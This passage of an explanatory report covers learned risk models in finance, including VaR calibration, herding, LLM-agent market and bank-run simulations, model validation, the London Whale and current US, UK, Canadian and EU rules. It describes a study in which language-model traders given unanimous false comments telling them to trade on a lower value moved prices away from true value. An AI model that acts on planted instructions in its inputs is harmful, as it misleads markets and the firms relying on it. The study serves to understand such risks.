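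With GARCH, the error was reversed. ACI had exceptions on 2.85% of the calmest days and only 0.29% of the most volatile ones. The VaR was too low in calm markets and too high in turbulent ones, although the overall exception rate of 1.14% looks fine.

Weighting recent data more heavily leaves fewer effective observations, so the method has to add a large safety margin. When Schmitt shortened the memory for historical simulation, so that a shortfall lost half its weight in about 70 trading days instead of about 350, the average VaR rose to $7.44 million and losses exceeded it on only 0.29% of days.

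Schmitt concludes that calibration complements a model that tracks changing risk but cannot replace one. Schmitt tested whether exceptions were predictable from earlier information, which they shouldn't be. GARCH with ACI passed on 13 of the 16 portfolios, calibrated trees on two to six, and historical simulation on at most one, regardless of how it was calibrated.

The tests cover only one-day forecasts for easily traded US shares. Other researchers have applied ACI to VaR for large panels of crypto-assets, according to *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026). This kind of calibration controls only how often losses exceed the VaR, so the ES could still be badly wrong.

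In a severe shift, recalibration can maintain the target reliability only by making the forecast useless. ACI recovered most of the lost reliability in Lee's three worst supply-chain tasks, but in one of them it did so by listing at least 74% of the 459 possible answers for each order. For a bank, the equivalent is a VaR so high that almost no position would be allowed.

### When to hand over to a simpler rule or a person

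Sometimes it is better to stop relying on the model for a while. A lender can send an application to a loan officer, and a fund can stop trading on a model's forecasts. A bank that already holds a position still needs a VaR estimate, so it would have to switch to a simpler model, such as GARCH, or use the higher of the two models' estimates.

Referring single cases to a person works well when the inputs are unusual. For example, a lender can flag applicants whose debts are higher than any in the training data. Using the model's own uncertainty to pick out cases needs more care. In Sanderink's tests, uncertainty was highest for the shares with the strongest predictions, so cutting every position in proportion to uncertainty would have cut the most promising ones most. Sanderink instead cut only the most uncertain 15% of positions, by 30% each.

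Deciding when to stop using the whole model is harder and has to rely on outcomes. Sanderink built a health index, mostly from how well recent rankings had matched actual returns, and stopped trading whenever it fell below a threshold. The index had an AUC of 0.72 for telling good days from bad ones, compared with 0.45 for a rule based on the VIX. It works mostly because a model that has just done well tends to keep doing well for a while.

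The rule stopped trading on 47.2% of days, with a reported precision of 80%. Sanderink describes this as the precision on bad days, but that would require at least 38% of all days to be bad, and the ranking failed on only about 34%. The figure does fit as the share of good days among those on which the rule traded. If so, out of every 100 days, the rule traded on about 53, of which 42 were good, and stopped on about 47, of which roughly 24 were good and 23 bad. So about half of its stops were false alarms, and it still traded on almost a third of the bad days.

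Those false alarms lowered the strategy's Sharpe ratio for 2016 to 2025 from 2.73 to 1.93. The rule also didn't reduce the largest loss during the difficult months of March to July 2024, which was 7.4% with or without it. Adjusting positions for volatility and capping the most uncertain ones reduced that loss to 6.7%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.88. A good day here means that the ranking was right on average, which doesn't always match the profit. In 2024, the ranking got worse while returns stayed high.

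Sanderink compared the health index with a simpler rule that stops trading when the VIX is high, over eight periods between 2018 and 2024. The health index was right in seven periods and the VIX rule in five. The VIX rule would have stopped trading in three periods when the ranking was working, in 2019 and in both halves of 2023. The health index's one miss was the meme-stock episode of 2021, when small investors drove up the prices of a few companies. The index stopped trading on 73% of the days in that period, but Sanderink judged each period by the index's average, which was just above the threshold. In the five crisis periods, each method was right four times.

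If half of the alarms are false, stopping is worthwhile only when a bad day costs more than a good day earns. This is more likely for a bank that could fail after one large loss than for a fund that trades small positions every day. The total cost of false alarms also grows with the number of models. If a bank applied the alarm for two exceptions in ten days to 100 trading desks, it would get about 20 false alarms a year even if every model were correct. If the bank raised a desk's VaR by 30% after each alarm while staff investigated, a desk at its VaR limit would have to sell almost a quarter of its positions.

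## What happens when many firms act on similar models?

When many firms act on similar models, they tend to sell the same assets at the same time, and the sales can cause losses that none of the models forecast. The best-documented cases, the crash of October 1987 and the losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007, involved fixed rules rather than learned models. The debate over whether learned models would make such episodes worse relies mostly on theory and simulated markets.

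### Risk that traders create themselves

A VaR model assumes that the market does not change in response to the model's forecasts. It therefore treats risk as exogenous, which Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, define as risk that comes from outside the financial system. They call risk endogenous when the system generates or amplifies it, which can happen whenever traders react to prices and their trades move prices. The paper compares exogenous risk to roulette, where the bets don't affect the wheel, and endogenous risk to poker, where the outcome depends on the other players.

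Their main example is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. Each pedestrian pushes slightly sideways with every step, and if thousands of people walk independently, the pushes cancel out. But when the bridge moved a little, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which made it move more. Engineers later found that the sway grew only slowly with up to 156 people on the bridge and rose sharply with ten more, so tests with 100 people would have suggested that it was safe.

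Danielsson and Shin accept that treating risk as exogenous, meaning unaffected by what traders do, does little harm when traders hold varied positions. A model that leaves out the effect of its users' trades on prices is therefore least accurate when most firms use one like it, and data from before it became popular can't show the problem.

### How a VaR limit forces sales

A firm at its VaR limit has to sell when volatility rises. A fund with a $2 million limit can hold $100 million of shares at a daily volatility of 0.86%, but has to sell about $50 million if volatility doubles to 1.72%.

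Suppose several funds hold the same shares under the same limit, and each $1 billion of sales in a day lowers the price by 3%. The table shows the next day's volatility, calculated from the resulting fall using the GARCH formula in the first section, and the position each fund may then hold.

| Funds selling | Price fall caused by their sales | Next day's volatility | Position each fund may hold | Further sales by all funds |
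|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 1.62% | $53 million | none |
| 20 | 3% | 1.88% | $46 million | $0.05 billion |
| 40 | 6% | 2.49% | $34 million | $0.5 billion |
| 60 | 9% | 3.27% | $26 million | $1.2 billion |

A fund selling alone could start buying again the next day. With 60 funds, the first round of sales costs each fund $4.5 million on the shares it kept, more than twice its VaR limit, and forces a second round that lowers the price by about another 3.5%. In this example the selling stops there, but it would last longer if each sale moved the price further as buyers withdrew, as usually happens in a crisis.

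In 1987 funds used portfolio insurance, which imitates an option by selling shares as prices fall and buying them as prices rise. Danielsson and Shin, drawing on the official inquiry, estimate that formal programs covered about $100 billion, or 3% of the market. The market fell about 10% from 14 to 16 October. The formulas required $12 billion of sales over that period, but the funds sold only about $4 billion, so they still had a large amount to sell when the market opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash.

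Regulators sometimes loosen the rules that force firms to sell assets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK suspended a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks, and US regulators gave banks capital relief in 2020 for a similar purpose.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds lost large amounts of money. They bought some shares and sold others short in roughly equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly have affected them. By the following week, newspapers were reporting losses of 5% to 30% for the month. The heavy losses began on 7 and 8 August, when the S&P 500 rose by 0.6% and 1.4%.

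Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the previous day's worst performers among about 3,600 US shares and sells short the best. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on three successive days, a total of 6.85%. That loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 volatility, and would have a probability of about one in 70 trillion if returns were independent and normally distributed. The strategy gained 5.92% on Friday 10 August, and its loss for the week was only 0.43%.

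Khandani and Lo argue that one or more large funds had to sell a portfolio of this kind quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Those sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of these funds then cut their positions to limit risk, which moved prices further. The rebound on Friday fits this account, because prices should recover when forced selling ends, but not when a strategy stops working.

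Leverage made the losses much larger. As more money went into such strategies, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To earn the 1998 return in 2007, a fund needed about $9 of positions for each dollar of capital, compared with $2 in 1998. At the 2007 leverage, the three-day loss would have been about 31% of its capital. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday to satisfy a risk limit took most of that loss and missed most of Friday's gain.

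The paper calls its hypotheses tentative and its evidence indirect. A follow-up by the same authors, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, supports the account with transactions data. It dates two bursts of selling to the mornings of 1 and 6 August, and finds that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew from the market starting on 8 August.

Similar holdings were enough to make the funds lose money together, even if their models differed. A fund with a better VaR model but the same shares would have lost about as much. Learned models raise the same concern if training on the same data leads firms to similar positions.

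### Will a learned model sell or hold?

In a crisis, every trading system has to either sell quickly or hold on, a choice that Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) call run or stay in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. They expect AI to amplify the old causes of crises rather than create new ones. Whether AI stabilizes or destabilizes the market depends mainly on the severity of the shock, the system's objective and its predictions of what others will do.

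In an invented example, a fund owes $40 million and holds bonds that will be worth $50 million if it keeps them and the market stays calm. Selling now brings in $48 million if the other funds hold and $42 million if they sell too. If it holds while the others sell, its bonds are worth only $35 million and the fund fails.

A system that maximizes the fund's average wealth should sell only if it estimates more than a 22% chance that the others will sell. If a more severe shock means that holding would leave the fund with $25 million instead of $35 million, the threshold falls to about 11%. A system instructed to keep the chance of failure below 1% should sell as soon as it estimates more than a 1% chance that the others will sell. If it takes into account that the other funds have the same instruction, even a small scare can lead it to sell, although all the funds would be better off if they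 all held.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that financial firms act as if they maximize profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care most about survival on the remaining day. AI systems with these goals would absorb small shocks by buying assets that had fallen too far, but would all sell after a large shock. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to lower everyday volatility and make extreme losses more common.

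The first to sell gets the best price, so an automated system that is going to sell does best to sell immediately. A crisis that once took days or weeks might therefore take minutes or hours, leaving people less time to intervene. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a crisis, but an automated system might have sold everything before anyone could reach its owner.

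If a central bank promised in advance to buy the bonds in the example at $43 million, holding would be at least as good as selling, whatever the others did. The central bank might never have to buy any. Danielsson and Uthemann favour automatic facilities of this kind, but warn that firms could exploit a badly designed one by taking more risk.

Their argument is theoretical, and it assumes that firms let AI systems sell without asking anyone, which few UK firms yet do.

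### The case that learned models would steady markets

Better forecasts could make forced sales rarer. If a model raised its VaR estimate gradually before a crash, a fund would spread its sales over weeks, while there were still buyers. But learned models have no clear record of forecasting crashes, and in early 2020 several did worse than simple formulas.

Learned models could also make firms' behaviour more varied, since most banks' capital models already rely on historical simulation and its relatives. In Brini's volatility study, a foundation model and a conventional formula made different errors, so if some funds used one and some the other, they would not all sell on the same day. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, instead expect firms to become more alike. They argue that AI will identify the best methods more reliably than people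 do, so firms will settle on a small set of similar techniques that work well most of the time but share the same blind spots. Good results in quiet years will then encourage firms to take more risk.

A third argument is that machines don't panic. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested this by running classic herding experiments with language models as participants. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did and decides whether to trade. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), the models followed their own hint in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and copy others, occurred in 0% to 9% of cases, compared with about 20% for people.

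However, when Hansen and Lee explicitly told the models to maximize profit, the models herded whenever herding was profitable. A trading firm would probably give its system that instruction. *Fin-Bias*, a study that Ren and colleagues review, found that models copy analysts' ratings when the ratings appear in their input. This copying would also make firms' decisions more alike.

### When traders run on language models

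*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compares the trades that seven language models chose in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, along with recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its trades that the gap explained and compared what was left. The more capable two models were on general benchmarks unrelated to finance, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, so buying models from several companies may not give firms much variety.

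This matters because averaging over many firms removes only the errors that they do not share. If N firms each have an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is:

(1 − ρ) · σ² / N + ρ · σ²

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. In the experiment, the second part was about half of σ², so the average of 100 firms would have a typical error 71% as large as a single firm's, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

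The similarity isn't necessarily a flaw, since capable models may agree on sensible reactions to trends and analysts' views, which are part of what remains after removing the effect of the gap. The sample is also small, with only seven models.

Ross and colleagues then built a market for one asset with language-model traders, traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 and then fell to 90. As they replaced more of the random traders with language models, the price stayed closer to the true value.

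The result reversed when the language models received false news. In every round, all of them received eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. With only language models trading, the price's average distance from the true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of trades by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model by the benchmarks, moved the price in the right direction, compared with 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

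This test is extreme because real traders rarely receive unanimous false advice in every round, and some would have sources that contradict it. The result shows that agreement between models can help or harm a market, depending on the quality of their shared information.

### When depositors run on language models

A bank run tests more directly what each system expects the others to do. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. The bank could repay everyone if enough depositors stayed, but early withdrawals forced it to sell assets at a discount. In a second simulation, eight lenders decided whether to renew a company's loans as they came due. The same model played every role in a trial, and each model had five trials per setting. The table shows how many trials ended without a failure.

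| Model | Bank survives | Bank survives when depositors can form a coalition | Company repays its loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GLM | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

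Overall, 77% of the bank simulations and 83% of the loan simulations ended in failure. The bank's failure rate fell to 26% with a coalition whose members promised to keep their money in the bank and could see how much the others had committed. Paying depositors to stay helped less, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Early commitments worked best. Across mechanisms and settings, 82% of simulations succeeded when more than 45% of the money was committed in the first three rounds, compared with 37% when at most 10% was.

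These failure rates are weak evidence about real banks. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which failure was likely without coordination, and they had no human players for comparison, so the results don't show that models withdraw more readily than people. The rules also made withdrawals likely, because each model stated a probability of withdrawing and the simulation then drew its action at random. A depositor that stated only 10% in every round would have a 72% chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds.

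DeepSeek never caused a bank failure but failed every time as a lender, so a model that behaves safely in one setting may not in another. A mix of models might be steadier than a single one, but the study didn't test mixtures.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026) simulates the US bank failures of March 2023, using language models as depositors who influence one another through a social network. In the simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured ones withdrew their money. The simulated panic spread to First Republic, which lost 40% of its deposits and failed, while a healthier regional bank lost 6%. This pattern resembles the real one, but look-ahead bias may explain part of the resemblance if the models were trained on accounts of the failures.

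### What simulated markets can show

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions strengthen it, but not how often it would operate in a real market, where firms borrow, hold many assets, have risk limits and can call one another. The simulated traders in Ross and colleagues' experiment had no VaR limit, so the experiment does not test the forced-selling loop.

The choice of trader also affects a simulation's results. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that markets of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 traders reproduced some patterns from experiments with people, but that the models' strategies varied less than people's. A simulation with such traders may therefore exaggerate herding among people but be realistic for a market in which many firms use the same model. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders acted on their stated expectations more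 consistently than people do, and that changing their prompts could make the market more stable.

Evidence from real markets would be more conclusive. Economists can already measure herding from trading records, but Ren and colleagues report that none of the studies they reviewed had applied these methods to AI agents trading live.

### Official views on shared models and suppliers

Central bankers have warned about shared models, though usually in general terms. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk, which might amplify volatility (Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025)). According to another Federal Reserve speech, AI in trading can both increase and decrease financial stability. In 2025 the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk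 Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a report on AI. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that firms with similar models will behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, present a mathematical model in which agents built on the same foundation model share a risk that neither adding agents nor monitoring can remove. They therefore recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. They call their numbers illustrative, and the size of this risk in practice is unknown.

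Official figures do not yet measure how concentrated firms' dependence on outside suppliers is. These suppliers provide about half of the AI systems that UK firms consider most important, but this would be much less worrying if there were fifty suppliers than if there were two. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that data supply is already concentrated in a few companies, such as Bloomberg, S&P Global and LSEG. Firms that buy the same data and analysis may detect and miss the same risks, even if each trains its own model.

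Supervisors could have the same blind spots as the firms they oversee. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) warn that authorities relying on the same AI system as those firms may notice a weakness only once a crisis has begun. They recommend that authorities run several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data.

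## Who checks these models, and what do the rules require?

A bank's own staff check its models, and supervisors check how well they do it. The UK expects banks to validate learned models much as they validate conventional ones, and Canada will from May 2027. US guidance issued in April 2026 covers boosted trees and forecasting networks but not generative AI, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance. The EU imposes the most detailed legal duties, but they apply only to models used to assess individuals' credit.

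### What validation involves

Before a bank replaces the GARCH model behind a trading desk's VaR with the small neural network described in the first section, people who did not build the network normally examine it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, divides this work into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

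Conceptual soundness concerns whether a model's design and assumptions suit its purpose. A reviewer can judge much of this for GARCH from its three parameters. If α + β is 0.98, a shock's effect halves in about 34 trading days, and the reviewer can compare that with past crises. The network has about 1,800 parameters, none of which is meaningful alone, so the reviewer has to test its behaviour. One test is to raise volatility and credit spreads and check that VaR doesn't fall. Another is to retrain the network from ten random starting points. If the ten copies' estimates of tomorrow's VaR range from $2.0 million to $2.8 million, the data don't determine it precisely. The US guidance treats interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as practical alternatives to checking the theory. Interpretability measures have faults too, such as the way Shapley values split importance among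 correlated inputs.

Outcomes analysis compares forecasts with what happened, as a backtest does. The result is less reliable for learned models because developers can try so many variants. A model with twice the correct exception rate passes a one-year backtest 44% of the time. If a team tries five such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. The real chance is lower because variants trained on the same data resemble each other. Even so, a validator needs data that the developers never saw, or has to wait for new data.

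Independent challenge, which US supervisors call "effective challenge", requires reviewers who understand the model, don't answer to the people who profit from it and have enough standing to force changes. Learned models are harder for reviewers to understand, especially when a supplier built them. The supplier may withhold the code, training data or method, but under the supervisors' guidance the bank should still understand how the model works and test its performance.

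Monitoring continues after approval. A bank might re-estimate a credit scorecard every few years but refit a neural network every month, so 50 networks would produce 600 new versions a year. Reviewers can't examine each one in depth, but they can approve the refitting procedure and limit what it may change. For example, if a refit moves the VaR of an unchanged portfolio by more than 10%, the old version could stay in use until someone finds out why.

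Finally, the bank needs a fallback in case it has to withdraw the model. This is easy for VaR because GARCH can run alongside the network every evening, although a desk at its limit has to sell after the switch if GARCH gives the higher VaR. A fallback is harder to maintain where the learned model has replaced people. If a language model reads 5,000 annual reports a year and an analyst needs two hours for each, withdrawing the model creates 10,000 hours of work a year, and the bank may no longer employ anyone to do it.

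### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost billions of dollars on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The press called one of the traders the London Whale because the positions were so large. The bank had changed its VaR model shortly before the worst losses. Both the old and new models were conventional.

The positions belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, measured by the net face value of its contracts. In January its VaR pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. The bank raised the limit temporarily, and at the end of the month it adopted a new model that cut the office's VaR from $132 million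 to $66 million. The office used the extra room to add positions.

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported from the bank's own investigation that part of the fall in VaR came from an error in a spreadsheet formula. The formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average, which halved the measured volatility. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The bank withdrew the model in May and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By the end of the year the losses had reached at least $6.2 billion.

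Validation failed in several ways here. The new model's result was 50% lower than the old model's on the same portfolio, which should have prompted a search for the cause. The office wanted the new model quickly because it needed relief from the limit. Staff ran the calculation by hand across spreadsheets that reviewers already knew were error-prone. Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge it.

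Even a correct VaR might not have prevented the losses. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly tolerated them or raised the limits. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase called the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor, which puts most of the blame on people.

If the same formula error had been present throughout training, a learned model would have learned to give the halved input more weight, because training compares its forecasts with actual losses. But if only the live spreadsheet had the error, the halved input would resemble that of a calm market, and the model's VaR would fall, much as JPMorgan's did. Validators of learned models therefore have to check that the live data match the training data, a tedious task that is easy to skip.

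### The United States since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on model risk management (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, under which banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year. The frequency now depends on the model. According to the consultancy Patomak, in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the agencies also dropped explicit expectations of bank boards.

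The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the guidance will matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". But a footnote in the Federal Reserve letter keeps open the possibility of action against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated VaR model would therefore have to show that it endangers the bank, not just that it was never validated.

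The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI because, in the agencies' view, they are new and changing fast. It therefore covers a boosted-tree default model but not a language model that rates a borrower's supplier risk. It is less clear whether it covers a generative adversarial network that produces market scenarios. Such a network is technically a generative model but has little in common with a chatbot, and the guidance doesn't define "generative AI". The guidance also excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", but this exclusion would not have applied to JPMorgan's model, which ran on spreadsheets but used statistical theory.

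In April the OCC also said that the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By early December 2026 they did not appear to have done so. Supervisors went ahead in other ways:

- In June, regulators began asking about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026)).
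- In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, as described by Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.
- By October, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.
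- In November, the agencies gave the public more time to comment on proposed guidance about outside suppliers (the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)).

The most detailed document is *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that the OCC published on 4 November. The name follows a recent executive order and refers to the technologies that the OCC previously called artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026). The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance leaves out. It sets the strength of controls by what could go wrong and how much the system can do unaided, not by how sophisticated it is. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By the same logic, a network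 that reports VaR to a risk manager needs lighter controls than one that trades the hedge itself.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists some steps a bank may take under the framework, including testing how it would suspend a system and carry on without it, and monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Banks do not have to follow the framework, and they are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Many probably will anyway, since it shows what examiners may ask.

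### What the Basel rules test

The guidance covers all kinds of models. Models used to set market-risk capital must also pass specific numerical tests. The Basel Committee finalized these tests in 2019, and they bind banks once their countries adopt them.

The capital figure depends on ES in a stress period, which is the worst 12 months since at least 2007 for the bank's present positions. Many risk factors lack prices that far back, so the bank calculates the stressed ES on a reduced set of factors and scales it up. If the reduced set gives an ES of $10 million in the stress period and $3.2 million today, and the full set gives $4 million today, the requirement is based on $10 million × 4 / 3.2 = $12.5 million. The reduced set's ES today must be at least 75% of the full set's, and here it is 80%.

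Each trading desk then has to pass two tests, the exception count described earlier and profit and loss attribution. The second test compares the daily profit that the risk model's factors imply with the profit that the desk's full pricing systems give for the same positions. Over 250 days, the rank correlation between the two series must be at least 0.80 and their distributions must be close. If the correlation is below 0.70, the desk has to fall back on the standard formula.

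A risk factor counts as modellable if it has at least 100 observed prices in a year, or at least 24 with no 90-day stretch containing fewer than four. Any other factor needs a separate capital charge, based on the loss in a stress scenario. Filling in missing prices with a generative model does not help a factor qualify, because only real transactions or firm quotes count.

These tests would exclude some learned models, however accurate they are. A network trained on a desk's total profit and loss has no risk factors to attribute profit to, and cannot revalue today's portfolio under 2008 conditions. A scenario generator that reprices each position could do both. Even then, a model's main strength may be adapting to current conditions, which would have little effect on the capital figure because that figure depends mostly on the stress period.

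The US agencies proposed their version in March 2026. The EU has postponed its version to January 2027, and the UK plans to allow internal models under the new rules from January 2028.

### The UK, Canada and the EU

SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks), took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks approved to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a weak model. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative output, so a language model that rates risks as "high" or "low" can count as a model. A named senior manager at each bank is responsible for the whole framework.

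Canada's banking supervisor published its revised guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions. It explicitly counts AI and machine learning methods as models and applies to each model from design to decommissioning, so institutions have to plan for a model's withdrawal from the start.

The EU AI Act treats AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, but not systems that detect financial fraud. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, control the quality of training data and design the system so that people can oversee it. The lender has to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. Breaches of the duties for high-risk systems can lead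 to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The law's recitals also say that models used to calculate banks' capital requirements shouldn't count as high-risk. A bank's default model may therefore be exempt from these duties when used to calculate capital but subject to them when used to reject a loan application. The credit-scoring category doesn't cover loans to companies or VaR models.

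| Rules | Legal force | Learned models | Generative AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance (SR 26-2) | Advice | Included | Excluded | Issued April 2026 |
| UK SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | Included | Included if it fits the definition of a model | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada E-23 | Supervisory expectation | Included | No exclusion | Takes effect May 2027 |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Law | Only for individuals' credit | Only for individuals' credit | Originally August 2026 |

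The date in the last row is uncertain because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, as the technical standards were not ready. For credit scoring, the duties would start by December 2027 at the latest. Lenders may already have to comply, depending on whether the proposal was adopted.

### Explicit rules or general principles?

Opponents of the US approach object mainly to the gap it leaves. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that the 2011 framework fitted language models badly but argues that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and the old system of one owner and one validator per model doesn't cover that. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the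 opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

The case for principles is that a detailed rule would soon be out of date. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators consider it impractical to issue definitive guidance at the current pace of change, but argues that banks still have to deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use their existing tools. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance.

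Britain has had the same argument. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the authorities for their wait-and-see approach, and they replied in April (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)). The Financial Conduct Authority still plans no AI-specific rules, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, but it is preparing examples of good and poor practice.

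The two sides are closer on learned risk models than on chatbots and agents, and neither proposes leaving a default model unvalidated. They mainly disagree about whether a bank will do costly checks on newer systems if no examiner can fault it for skipping them. The London Whale case is a reason to doubt that it will, but it also counts against the view that explicit expectations are enough, because JPMorgan's weak validation happened while the stricter 2011 guidance was in force.

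### Doubts about the person in the loop

Many banks respond to the risks of generative AI by having an employee approve each output, an arrangement called human-in-the-loop. In May 2026, regulators, including Bank of England executives, warned that this is inadequate. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would for a process without AI (Alexander 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

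Firms told the Bank of England at roundtables that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as AI agents spread, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reported the same problem in February in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*.

If a system makes 10,000 lending decisions a day and a careful check takes five minutes, the lender needs about 104 full-time reviewers to check them all. Two reviewers could check about 200. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, those two have an 87% chance of seeing at least one error that day, but if a single decision is disastrous, they have a 2% chance of seeing it. Reviewers who approve hundreds of good outputs in a row may also stop looking closely.

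Checking a sample of decisions suits frequent, small errors, such as slightly wrong credit decisions. For rare, large errors, it is safer to set a limit that the system cannot exceed, such as a maximum loan size or a cap on each hedge. Regulators are moving towards offering a choice of such arrangements. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, lists six forms of human oversight, starting with direct approval of every decision, according to the law firm Freshfields. The OCC's examiner framework distinguishes approval in advance from "human-on-the-loop" monitoring, in which a person watches the system and can step in.

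That second arrangement needs someone who will intervene. In 2012, JPMorgan had staff monitoring the Chief Investment Office's risk limits, and those limits were breached more than 330 times.
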